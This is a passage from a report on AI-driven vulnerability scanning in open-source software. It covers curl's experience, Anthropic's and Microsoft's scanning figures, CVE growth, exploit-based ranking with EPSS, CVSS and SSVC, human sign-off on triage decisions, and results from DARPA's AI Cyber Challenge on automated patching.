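Yet the same scanner had already found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher using it reported that curl could keep a pointer to memory it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data while curl was uploading a file, then make curl run the data as code. Stenberg thinks a successful attack would be very difficult, because the upload must be about the right size and the memory must be laid out in a particular way. The team still rated the flaw high severity, its first such rating since 2023,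 and released the next version two weeks early to fix it.

That one finding probably mattered more than all 45 in November. Precision counts every confirmed vulnerability equally, so it would have been a poor guide to whether curl should keep using the scanner.

### Hours, duplicates and a month off

Each report to curl takes hours or days to check. Stenberg (2025) writes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that this work usually involves several members of the security team. If two people each spent four hours on every report, seven reports a week would take 56 hours, more than a full-time job.

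Better reports take longer to check. A quick search is enough to reject a report about an invented function, but when a report correctly describes odd behaviour, someone has to do the harder work of deciding whether an attacker could use it. The reports are also hundreds of lines long and often repetitive. Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short paragraph in their own words, partly to test whether they understand the flaw.

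The maintainers handled no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg says the relief was immediate and the team returned to features and documentation it had neglected. When the pause ended, the team knew of no harm from it, but it was too early to be sure.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, where more people can help assess them. Attackers can also read about these flaws before a fix is released, but Stenberg accepts this risk because the flaws are minor.

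Public reports may also reduce duplicates, which arise when many people run the same few models on the same code. RoboRhythms' *The AI Bug Report Problem Linus Torvalds Just Named* quotes Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, complaining in May that maintainers had to reply that a flaw "was already fixed a week/month ago". Each sender gains from filing a report and has little reason to check whether someone else has already filed it. The blog post *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source* says the kernel's developers also made such reports public, and it recommends that people send fixes, as the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman does.

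Smaller projects have less capacity to handle these reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Some projects now get hundreds at once, and many of the senders can't answer follow-up questions, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) argues that companies such as Google and Microsoft suffer less because they don't depend on volunteers. But Grant Bourzikas, chief security officer at the internet company Cloudflare, told CyberScoop that AI scanners had made triage worse, producing more false positives in languages such as C and C++ and reports full of speculation.

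In October 2026 GitHub limited how many private vulnerability reports one account can file in a day, though projects can exempt researchers they trust. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) points out in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* that the limit controls the volume of reports but does not establish which ones are right. Evans (2026) reports in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* that researchers are using the private channel at a record scale. Part of that growth must come from more projects opening the channel, so it does not show how much each project's load has risen.

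### Checking findings before sending them

Whoever runs a scan can spare maintainers work by triaging the findings first. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried this in a pilot with six open-source projects, including the image-processing program ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. GitHub's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes how the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports.

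*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, describes how a Microsoft security model, part of the MDASH project, scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers.

The manual work took about two days per project, for an average of 16 or 17 reports. That is roughly one person-hour per report if one researcher did the checking, or nearly seven if all seven did. Microsoft paid for this work, which volunteers would otherwise have done.

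By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a report used to take between 30 minutes and an hour, and that the checked reports with suggested fixes made the work much faster. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, since repairs depend on maintainers' limited time.

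These results are encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so the projects might have fixed many of the same flaws without the suggested repairs. The drop from thousands to 99 doesn't give a false discovery rate, because the filtering removed duplicates as well as mistakes. The 55 fixes show that at least 56% of the 99 reports were worth acting on. The true share is probably higher, since some of the other 44 may not have been dealt with yet.

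Staff at the Apache Software Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August 2026. Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) explains that outsiders were going to send AI findings anyway, and that even constructive ones could take up too much of the maintainers' time. The foundation preferred to run the scans with the projects and give the model enough context to make its output worth reading. Its security team therefore began writing threat models, which set out what each program is meant to defend against. Without a threat model, the AI can only guess whether strange behaviour matters. The foundation was still passing the results to the projects when it published this account, so it could not yet report how many were confirmed.

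### Anthropic's 94% and what it counts

Anthropic has published more figures than any other company about its scans of open-source code. It uses six outside security firms to reproduce findings, judge whether they are real and rate their severity. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
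| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but that figure and curl's 11% measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts flaws as confirmed even if someone had already reported them or maintainers are unlikely to fix them, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code. Many of the 36 ordinary bugs at curl might have counted as confirmed by that standard. A closer comparison is with the 91% of findings at curl that described a real problem, which is nearly as high.

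The firms also did not review a random sample, because Anthropic prioritizes findings of high and critical severity. Five in six candidates have had no review, and nobody knows whether 94% of those would hold up. The figure also excludes most of what maintainers have received, because 63% of the findings Anthropic sent them skipped the outside check. Anthropic notes that these may include false positives.

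Anthropic's models also rate findings as more severe than maintainers do. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. They therefore disagreed about whether a finding was high or critical in at least 40% of cases.

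It is more likely that Claude overrated the findings than that maintainers played down flaws in their own code. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports this, since vendors that disagreed with the National Vulnerability Database tended to give higher scores than it did. The curl team lowered the only medium rating to low and decided that 40 of the 45 findings had no security severity. A team that sorted its queue by the model's own ratings would put nearly everything at the top.

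Garrity also doubts the confirmed share, because at the time Anthropic's public ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed. This is weak evidence of false positives, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details. However, Anthropic did lower three of its totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated one another.

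Anthropic set up OSS Scanner because human review was too slow. When the service opened, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that sending maintainers unreviewed findings solves Anthropic's problem but solves theirs only if they have the time. Anthropic partly agrees, as its own *OSS Scanner* recommends the service to projects that already keep up with their verified serious reports.

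Delaying reports for review is also risky. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and if other researchers can find a flaw while it waits for review, attackers can too.

### What the success stories leave out

The most impressive field results are totals of fixed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's list of security updates from spring 2026 includes 271 fixes in Firefox and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. OpenAI confirmed 948 ways to take over a Linux machine. Companies had tested and reviewed this software for years, so the totals are strong evidence that earlier methods had missed many vulnerabilities. The update totals may include flaws that people found without AI.

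Like Microsoft's counts of MDASH fixes, these totals leave out the findings that engineers rejected. Almost any team would want the same tool if Firefox's developers had read only 300 findings to get their 271 fixes, but few teams would have time to use it if that had taken 10,000.

Repeated scans of the same program give some idea of what earlier scans missed. By May 2026 curl's developers had used three AI analysers for eight to ten months, which led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability*. A scan with Claude Mythos then produced five findings, one of which was a new vulnerability. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. The team had by then accepted one of these as a vulnerability,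 according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

The October release fixed 22 more vulnerabilities, including the one rated high, and Anthropic's November batch added five. Vulnerabilities usually stay in code for years, so most of these were probably there during the earlier scans, though some may have been new. A clean result from any one of those tools would have been poor evidence that curl was safe.

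The choice of projects affects the results. All six projects in the Microsoft pilot came from a GitHub programme that funds open-source security, so they were probably readier to make fixes than a typical volunteer project. Curl is unusually well tested, and its serious and obvious flaws are mostly gone, so what remains for a scanner to report is mostly bugs and oddities. A less carefully maintained program would probably have more real vulnerabilities among the findings.

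Most of these figures also come from companies with something to sell. Microsoft announced a new security model alongside the pilot's results, and Anthropic sells access to the models whose findings it counts. VulnCheck also has commercial reasons to scrutinise such claims. Stenberg seems to have less reason to favour either side, since curl has benefited from the tools and suffered from the reports. But he writes about only one project, which uses one language and has an experienced security team.

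### What carries over to code under development

Nearly all of this evidence comes from scans of code that people already use. The main exception is curl, whose developers run two AI review tools, GitHub's Copilot and Augment Code, on merge requests before accepting them. Stenberg reports that the bots regularly find problems that the developers then fix, and that "our merges would be worse without them". The project still merges bugs, and his assessment is an experienced maintainer's judgement, since he gives no count of the bots' false alarms or of the vulnerabilities they prevented.

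Confusing bugs with vulnerabilities should do much less harm at this stage. When a flaw is in a released version of curl, calling it a vulnerability means the maintainers have to assign a CVE, write an advisory and ask users to update. In a merge request, the developer can fix the code without working out whether an attacker could have exploited the mistake. For new code, the relevant figure from Anthropic's batch may be the 91% of findings that described a real problem, rather than the 11% that described a vulnerability. The distinction still matters if the tool can block a merge, or if the team has more findings than it can fix.

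Each check should also take less time, because the code is still fresh in the author's mind. At curl, much of the effort goes into understanding a stranger's long report about code written years ago. Duplicates should be rarer, since nobody outside the team is scanning the unfinished change. A team can also decide how often to scan and how many findings to accept, whereas curl had to close its inbox for a month to get that control.

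New code may contain more vulnerabilities for a scanner to find, because nobody has yet removed the easy mistakes. By the earlier arithmetic, a higher base rate would raise precision. But new code also tends to have fewer tests and less documentation than curl, so the model has less evidence of whether a behaviour is intended. Apache addresses this by writing down what a program must defend against before scanning it, which should work at least as well for a team that is still building the program.

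## Ranking findings for human attention

A team with more findings than it can review has to choose which ones people read first. For flaws that already have a CVE, data on real attacks gives a better order than severity scores do. No such data exists for flaws in unreleased code, so the team has to rank them by other facts, such as whether an outsider's input can reach the code and when the code goes live.

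### Twice as many CVEs

By VulnCheck's count, the number of CVEs published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. The total for all of 2025 was 48,150 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

FIRST, which also forecasts CVE numbers, had expected far fewer. Its median forecast in February was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). A mid-year update raised the forecast to about 66,000, but by the end of September the count was already above 70,000, which was still within the February interval.

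The causes of the growth changed during the year. Gamblin (2026), a member of FIRST's forecasting team, found in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* that more than half of the growth from January to April came from GitHub, which was giving CVE numbers to advisories it had published earlier. Flaws found by AI were then less than 1% of the total. By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to searches with AI. Microsoft's monthly security releases fit that account. They averaged about 100 advisories before June, then reached 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to Dontje (2026) in *There's only so much code*.

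### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers use very few of these flaws, though nobody knows exactly how many. The best-known list is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted its entries at the end of November. Google keeps its own tally, which Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports, and the website Zero Day Clock combines several catalogues. These are the figures for 2026:

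| Who counted | Period | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | to 27 November | 324 (224 in the same period of 2025) |
| Google | January to August | 141 (127 in all of 2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | first eight months | 674 |
| VulnCheck | to 13 November | 1,363 |

VulnCheck reports that the share of published flaws that are exploited is steady at about 1.4%. Zero Day Clock deliberately does not calculate a share, for good reasons. The number of CVEs grew partly because more organisations may now issue them, and the catalogues date a flaw by when they listed it, so a flaw from 2019 can count towards 2026. Of the 324 flaws CISA added to its catalogue, 231 have a 2026 CVE number, and those 231 are roughly 0.2% of the CVEs published this year. That share will rise as attackers exploit more of this year's flaws, and every catalogue misses attacks that nobody noticed. Still, by any of these counts,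 the great majority of published flaws have no recorded attack.

### More discovery than danger

Reported vulnerabilities have increased faster than exploited ones. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that by the end of September the number of CVEs was up 105% on the year before, while additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws were up only 37%. Those additions had grown by 30% the previous year. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that attackers had already exploited three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release and one of the 1,415 in October's when Microsoft published them.

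Because of this gap, FIRST's mid-year update advised teams that maintain code to prepare for roughly double the work, but told teams that patch live systems to expect a steady load, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Part of the reasoning, given in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), is that software makers were fixing more flaws in each release but not releasing more often, and a company that installs one update gets all of its fixes at once.

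The prediction of a steady load looked right until the summer. From January to July, CISA added 172 flaws to its list, against 152 in the same months of 2025. But from August to 27 November it added 152, against 72 a year earlier. This doesn't prove that attacks doubled, because CISA may have been quicker to list flaws, but it is hard to reconcile with a steady load. The load didn't seem steady at Bank of America either. Hendrix and Faler (2026) mention in *Bugmageddon?* that the bank brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

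Some of the new flaws are serious. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) counted about 1,300 flaws of high or critical severity that notable organisations disclosed in June, some 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Trend Micro's *making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026) finds that the share of CVEs rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. Both can be true, because a smaller share of a much larger total can still be more flaws, and Emberson also counted those rated high.

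The figures on speed appear to conflict more sharply. VulnCheck found a median of 120 days between a CVE's publication and its exploitation in 2025, and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Yet the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days in the third quarter, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 followed only 43 newly exploited flaws, all of high or critical severity, while VulnCheck's catalogue is far larger. Attackers probably exploit serious flaws in widely used products within days, and the rest much later or never.

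A team can handle most published CVEs through routine updates, but it may have less than a week to deal with the few that attackers want to exploit.

### Three aids for ranking published flaws

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws is the simplest aid. The agency adds a flaw if it has a CVE, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear remedy. An entry is a strong reason to act, but the lack of one means little because CISA can't list a flaw until someone has used it in an attack. On 1 May 2026 the catalogue had 1,587 entries, fewer than one for every 200 CVEs.

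The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, is meant to give earlier warning by estimating the probability that someone will try to exploit each CVE in the next 30 days. Its developers collect records of attack attempts from network sensors and describe every CVE by features such as its vendor, its age, its type of weakness and whether working attack code is public. They train a model to find which combinations of features preceded attacks. The model rescores every CVE daily, so a score can jump when someone publishes attack code.

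Le and colleagues survey the decade of research that led to this approach. In 2010, Bozorgi and colleagues predicted exploits from written descriptions of flaws. Five years later, Sabottke and colleagues showed that Twitter posts could reveal exploits sooner than expert-checked databases did. They also warned against treating every published demonstration of an exploit as a sign of real attacks, since many never lead to any.

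EPSS estimates how likely attempts to exploit a flaw are anywhere in the world, so a flaw in a database server gets the same score for a bank that exposes the server to the internet as for a school that keeps it switched off. The score also leaves out how much damage an attack would do.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) takes those local facts into account. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed it as an alternative to CVSS, and it produces an action instead of a number. Someone answers a few questions, and each answer selects a branch of a decision tree. In CISA's version, the questions are whether anyone has exploited the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control the attacker would gain, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. Every path ends in one of four actions: Track, Track* (watch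 more closely), Attend or Act.

A directive that CISA issued to US federal agencies in June 2026 works similarly. As Cornelißen summarises it, an agency asks whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could fully automate the attack, and whether the attacker would get partial or full control. The answers determine the agency's deadline for a fix.

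The catalogue and EPSS help answer the question about attacks, and the tree combines that answer with what only the organisation knows about its own systems.

### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures show how well a ranking rule picks out the flaws that attackers exploit. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule selects for fixing, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. These are recall and precision, respectively, applied to whether a flaw is exploited instead of whether it is real.

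FIRST has published a comparison covering 139,473 CVEs, 3,852 of which had exploitation attempts in a 30-day period in October 2023:

| Rule | Share of all CVEs to fix | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with CVSS 7 or above | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| Fix everything with EPSS of 10% or above | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

Picking CVEs at random would have an efficiency of 2.8%, because that share of the whole set was exploited. Ranking by CVSS was only slightly better, at 4.0%. Ranking by EPSS was more than 20 times as efficient as picking at random.

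The EPSS rule missed over a third of the exploited flaws. The CVSS rule required about 80,000 fixes and covered some 3,170 exploited flaws, while the EPSS rule required about 3,700 fixes and covered some 2,430. The CVSS rule therefore covered about 730 more exploited flaws with 76,000 more fixes, or about one for every hundred extra fixes. A team with a very low tolerance for risk might consider the extra work worthwhile if most of the fixes arrive in automatic updates.

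The comparison probably makes EPSS look better than it is. FIRST maintains EPSS, and the sensors used to test its predictions are the same kind that supplied its training data. Attacks that no sensor recorded are treated as if they never happened. The figures are also three years old and come from an earlier version of the model. But the difference in efficiency is so large that these problems are unlikely to reverse it.

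Gamblin projected that only 69 of the 10,800 CVEs expected from GitHub and VulnCheck between May and December would need prompt action, meaning they would be in CISA's catalogue or have an EPSS score above 10%. If EPSS misses flaws at the rate it did in 2023, some of the other 10,731 will need action too.

### Why unreleased code needs other evidence

A flaw in a merge request has no CVE, so it has no EPSS score and cannot be in CISA's catalogue. Nobody has attacked it, because the code isn't running anywhere an attacker can reach. A team that sorted its findings by EPSS would leave every flaw in its own new code unranked.

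The libraries that the code uses are an exception. EPSS and the catalogue do apply if the online shop depends on an image library with a published CVE. For the shop's own code, the team needs facts that are available before release, and five are especially useful.

An input that triggers the flaw, such as one that makes an online shop return another customer's orders, proves that the finding is real but doesn't show how much the flaw matters.

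**Reachability from untrusted input** is whether text, files or requests from outsiders can get to the faulty line. Researchers have used it to predict exploitation from code alone, without a CVE, so the approach suits unreleased code. Le and colleagues describe a 2014 study of the Apache web server in which Younis and colleagues trained a model on whether the program's entry points could reach a vulnerable function and whether those entry points made dangerous system calls.

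**Exposure.** A flaw in a page that any visitor can open is more dangerous than the same flaw behind a staff login. Of the 43 newly exploited flaws that Rapid7 tracked, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rapid7 tracked only high-severity flaws and CVSS gives higher scores to flaws that need no login. KBY Technologies also notes that CISA's list often includes gateways and other products at the edge of a network.

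One factor in ranking findings is the value of what the code protects. Real orders, payments and control of the server are worth more to an attacker than a list of opening hours.

A flaw in code that ships on Friday needs attention before an equally serious one in code that ships in March. Release dates don't help rank published flaws, which are already live when a team learns of them.

The coverage and efficiency of such rankings are hard to measure because attackers have no chance to exploit a flaw that the team fixes before release. The argument for using these five facts therefore relies on reasoning and on what attackers do with released software.

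### Five findings in three orders

Suppose the online shop plans a release for Friday and a scanner reports five findings. The model score is the scanner's confidence that the finding is real, based on reading the code. The CVSS score reflects the severity suggested by the code alone. The findings and model scores are invented.

| Finding | What the scanner reported | Model score | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
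| Order search | Text from a visitor reaches a database query unprotected | 0.80 | 9.8 |
| Invoice page | A logged-in customer can open other people's invoices by changing a number | 0.45 | 6.5 |
| Password reset | Reset codes depend on the clock, so an attacker might guess one | 0.70 | 7.4 |
| Image resizer | A malformed picture crashes the program | 0.99 | 7.5 |
| Demo script | Typed text reaches a database query unprotected | 0.97 | 9.8 |

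The team has information that the scanner lacks. The order search and the invoice page go live on Friday, but the password reset stays switched off until next month. The image resizer handles only pictures from the shop's own photographer. The demo script runs on a laptop at trade fairs, with no network connection and a database of invented orders. After the scan, an agent ran the code on a test machine. It retrieved other customers' orders through the order search and crashed the image resizer. It did not test the invoice page, because nobody had told it who may see which invoice.

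The team uses a small tree modelled on SSVC, with questions that suit unreleased code. It asks them in order and stops at the first "no":

| Question | Action if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Will the code handle real data or real users? | Record the finding |
| Can an outsider's input reach the code? | Treat it as an ordinary bug |
| Could an attacker gain private data, money or control of a machine? | Fix it in routine work |
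| Does the code go live in the next release? | Fix it before it goes live |
| Has anyone shown that the flaw triggers? | Check it before the release |

If every answer is yes, the team fixes the flaw before anything else. The three methods give these orders:

| Finding | Rank by model score | Rank by CVSS | Rank by tree | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order search | 3 | joint 1 | 1 | Fix first |
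| Invoice page | 5 | 5 | 2 | Check before Friday |
| Password reset | 4 | 4 | 3 | Fix before next month |
| Image resizer | 1 | 3 | 4 | Ordinary bug |
| Demo script | 2 | joint 1 | 5 | Record |

The order search ranks only third by model score because the visitor's text passes through three files, and the model could not rule out that one of them sanitizes it. It ranks joint first by CVSS, which rates the damage on the assumption that the flaw is real. It stays at the top in the decision tree because the agent has shown that the attack works and because the page opens on Friday.

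The demo script contains the same mistake in a single short function, so the model was more confident about it. CVSS gives it the same 9.8 because the code is equally bad. The tree puts it last because an attacker would need the laptop and would gain only made-up orders.

The image resizer finding ranks first by model score because the code is obviously missing a length check, and the score reflects certainty rather than harm. It ranks third under CVSS because a crash doesn't expose or change any data, and fourth in the tree because no outsider can supply an image. If the shop later lets customers upload photos, the finding has to move up.

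The invoice page moves up the ranking the most. The model's assessment was uncertain because nothing in the code states who may open an invoice, and the CVSS score is lower because an attacker needs a login and can only read data. But anyone can open an account at the shop, then collect every customer's name and address by trying each invoice number in turn. A developer who knows the rule about invoices could probably confirm the flaw in a few minutes.

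The password reset moves from fourth to third only because two findings drop below it and one climbs above it. If the team brought its launch forward to Friday, the password reset would need a check before the release, like the invoice page.

If the team had time for only two findings before Friday and ranked them by model score, it would work on the image resizer and the demo script and release both flaws that endanger customers. If it ranked them by CVSS, it would work on the order search and the demo script. Only the tree ranks the two dangerous flaws, in the order search and the invoices, above the rest.

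The tree is coarse, so 40 findings might end in the same action. The team can then use the model score to order them, which is safer than using it to decide what to ignore. The tree is also vulnerable to a wrong "no" near the top, which gives a serious flaw the lowest priority whatever the other answers are. Such an answer is an assurance of safety, and the models in Liu and Gao's experiments often failed to check such assurances. Each "no" should therefore come with evidence that someone can inspect, such as the setting that keeps the password reset switched off.

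### What a finding should carry before a person sees it

The maintainers of Lodash, a widely used JavaScript library, close about 95% of the vulnerability reports they receive, many of which include a demonstration that runs. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for open-source maintainers, uses this figure to argue that the project, not the reporter, decides what counts as a vulnerability. A demonstration that runs is not enough to establish that a report describes one.

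A team can ask its scanner for the following before a finding reaches anyone:

- the file, the lines and the version of the code
- the route that outside input takes to the flaw, function by function
- two or three sentences on who the attacker is, what access they need, what they gain and which rule in the team's threat model this breaks
- an input that triggers the flaw, with the output from running it, or the reason there is none
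- any assumption that the scanner could not check, for example that some caller can pass a zero
- the answers behind any severity score, each with the line of code that supports it
- links to other findings with the same cause.

A program can check much of this automatically by looking up whether the named functions exist and running the input against the current code. These checks would have eliminated many of the invented reports that curl's maintainers had to read. If something is missing, the finding should go back to the scanner first. If the scanner still can't supply an input, a person should get the finding, marked as unproven, because some real flaws are hard to trigger.

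### Decisions for a model and decisions for a named person

A model can make a triage decision on its own if a program can verify the result or a person can easily undo it. Many routine decisions qualify. A model can group apparent duplicates, as long as it keeps every original, because findings with the same cause may still need separate fixes. It can also send a finding to whoever last worked on the code and request missing details. It can move a finding up the queue, because a mistake there wastes only a few minutes of someone's time.

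Moving a finding out of sight is different, because nobody may ever look at it again. These decisions need a named person:

- dismissing a finding as false or harmless
- accepting that no outsider can reach the code
- releasing the program with a flaw that the team knows about
- deciding what the program is supposed to protect
- telling anyone outside the team about the flaw.

Recording who made a decision matters because the reasons for it can stop being true. When the shop starts to accept customers' photos, someone has to remember that the image resizer was safe only because customers couldn't supply pictures. The record of a dismissal should include that condition, so that a change to the upload code reopens the finding. Relying on one person is not quite enough, though. Alpha-Omega notes that in most open-source projects a private report reaches a single person, and recommends that several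 people share the triage.

When a team has thousands of findings, too many for a person to dismiss one by one, a person can approve a rule and let a program apply it. For CodeQL's false null-pointer reports on gpac, for example, a developer could confirm once that the functions involved never return a null pointer, and a program could then close every report that depends on that fact. Findings that nobody has time to review should stay open at the bottom of the queue, so that they can still move up if new information comes in.

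The curl project's decision to take reports of less severe flaws in public moves most of the work out of its private queue. According to Cornelißen, over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. But the person reporting a flaw chooses the channel, and may expose a serious flaw by underrating it. A team that lets a model route findings by severity takes the same risk.

### Rechecking what the team dismissed

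A team that accepts a false finding soon discovers the mistake, because a developer tries to fix the flaw and can't find it. But if the team dismisses a real flaw, it won't notice until someone attacks. It can learn how often it dismisses real flaws only by rechecking a sample of dismissed findings.

Suppose a model recommends dismissing 1,000 findings, a person approves the dismissals after a quick look, and an engineer later rechecks 100 of them at random. If 4% of the dismissed findings are real vulnerabilities, as in the trial at Tencent, the engineer should find about four and has a 98% chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 25, the chance of finding at least one falls to 64%. At the earlier estimate of $36 per check, 100 checks cost $3,600.

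If the engineer finds no real flaws among the 100 sampled findings, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 30 real flaws in the pile. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the limit for closing findings unread in the earlier example, the engineer would have to recheck about 1,500 findings without finding a single real flaw, which would cost $54,000. Few teams can afford enough rechecks to show that a filter is safe to leave unchecked, though a smaller sample can still reveal one that is failing badly.

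The team should draw the sample at random to get an unbiased estimate of the error rate. It can add extra checks on its most sensitive code, but should count those separately. The engineer should not see the earlier verdict or the reasons for it, and the sample should include some confirmed findings so that the engineer can't assume the answer is always "false". The team should also draw a new sample whenever it changes the model or the prompt, since the old error rate no longer applies.

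Dismissals that people made on their own also belong in the sample. A developer who has rejected 30 false alarms in a row may reject the next finding out of habit, and a recheck is one of the few ways to catch this mistake.

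## Planning, writing and checking fixes

After a team has confirmed and ranked a finding, writing the patch is often the quickest remaining step. AI agents can do it in under an hour. But in several recent tests, about four in ten patches that passed the usual checks were still wrong. Even a correct patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it.

### Six steps after a confirmed finding

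Suppose the online shop's owners also sell their software to other retailers, who run it on their own servers. Version 3 is the newest, but some retailers still use versions 1 and 2, and all three contain the bad query.

| Step | For the bad query | What tends to slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | Trace the visitor's text and look for other queries built the same way | Few people know the code |
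| Choose a patch or a workaround | Rewrite the query, or switch off the search box for now | Someone has to approve the loss of a feature |
| Test | Repeat the attack, then check that ordinary searches still work | Reviewers' time, missing tests |
| Release | Publish a new version 3 and an advisory | Approval and timing |
| Carry the fix to older versions | Adapt it to versions 1 and 2, where the code differs | Nobody keeps track of which versions need it |
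| Install | Each retailer updates its server | Fear of breaking a working shop |

A workaround reduces the danger without removing the flaw. For example, switching off a vulnerable search box takes minutes and is easy to undo, but customers lose the feature, and the danger returns if someone switches it back on before the flaw is fixed.

AI speeds up only part of this work, mainly finding the cause and writing the patch. If a repair takes eight hours, including two to write the patch, an agent that does all the writing raises a team's output from ten repairs a month to about 13. Making decisions can take far longer than writing code. The PHP Foundation, which supports development of the PHP programming language, blamed consensus-based decisions and a shortage of specialists for months of delay in fixing one critical flaw, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability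 IDs Leak* (2026).

### Results of the AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, in 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on open-source programs in C and Java. The organisers had planted most of the flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results for all the teams together:

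| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 (68%) |
| Real, unplanted flaws found | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | 11 |
| Average time to submit a patch | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per task | about $152 |

The systems patched 68% of all 63 planted flaws, and 80% of the 54 they found. Some accounts still use an earlier total of 70 planted flaws, which DARPA has corrected. A team that used only one of the seven systems should expect lower figures.

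DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the $152 as the cost of any successful task, not just a patch. A task could be an input that triggers a flaw, a patch, a correct judgement on someone else's report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws with patches, though that money also paid for the search for flaws, and the teams duplicated much of one another's work.

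All 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs, and none of the six real flaws in C were patched. *SoK*, a later analysis by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), counts 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

Zhang, Park and colleagues also measured the share of each team's submitted patches that were correct. The winner, Team Atlanta, reached 84% and the runner-up 79%, but two other finalists scored only 32% and 23%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several attack inputs, fuzz the patched program, or have a model review the patch.

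### Stopping a crash without removing its cause

A patch can pass every test and still be wrong, as a small flaw in PHP shows. The flaw is the main example in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026). PHP's `range` function lists the values between two endpoints, so `range(9.9, '0')` should have returned ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, but it crashed.

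Inside the function, each endpoint has a type code, which is 5 for a decimal number, 6 for text and 7 for the quoted 0 in this call. The function added the two codes and treated the endpoints as numbers if the sum was below 12, and as text otherwise. Here 5 + 7 is 12, so it treated 9.9 as text, tried to read letters from a place in memory where there were none, and crashed.

PHP's developers removed the cause of the crash by replacing the sum with a separate check of each code. The AI's patch kept the faulty sum and added a check just before the point where the crash occurs. This check stops with an error if either endpoint isn't text.

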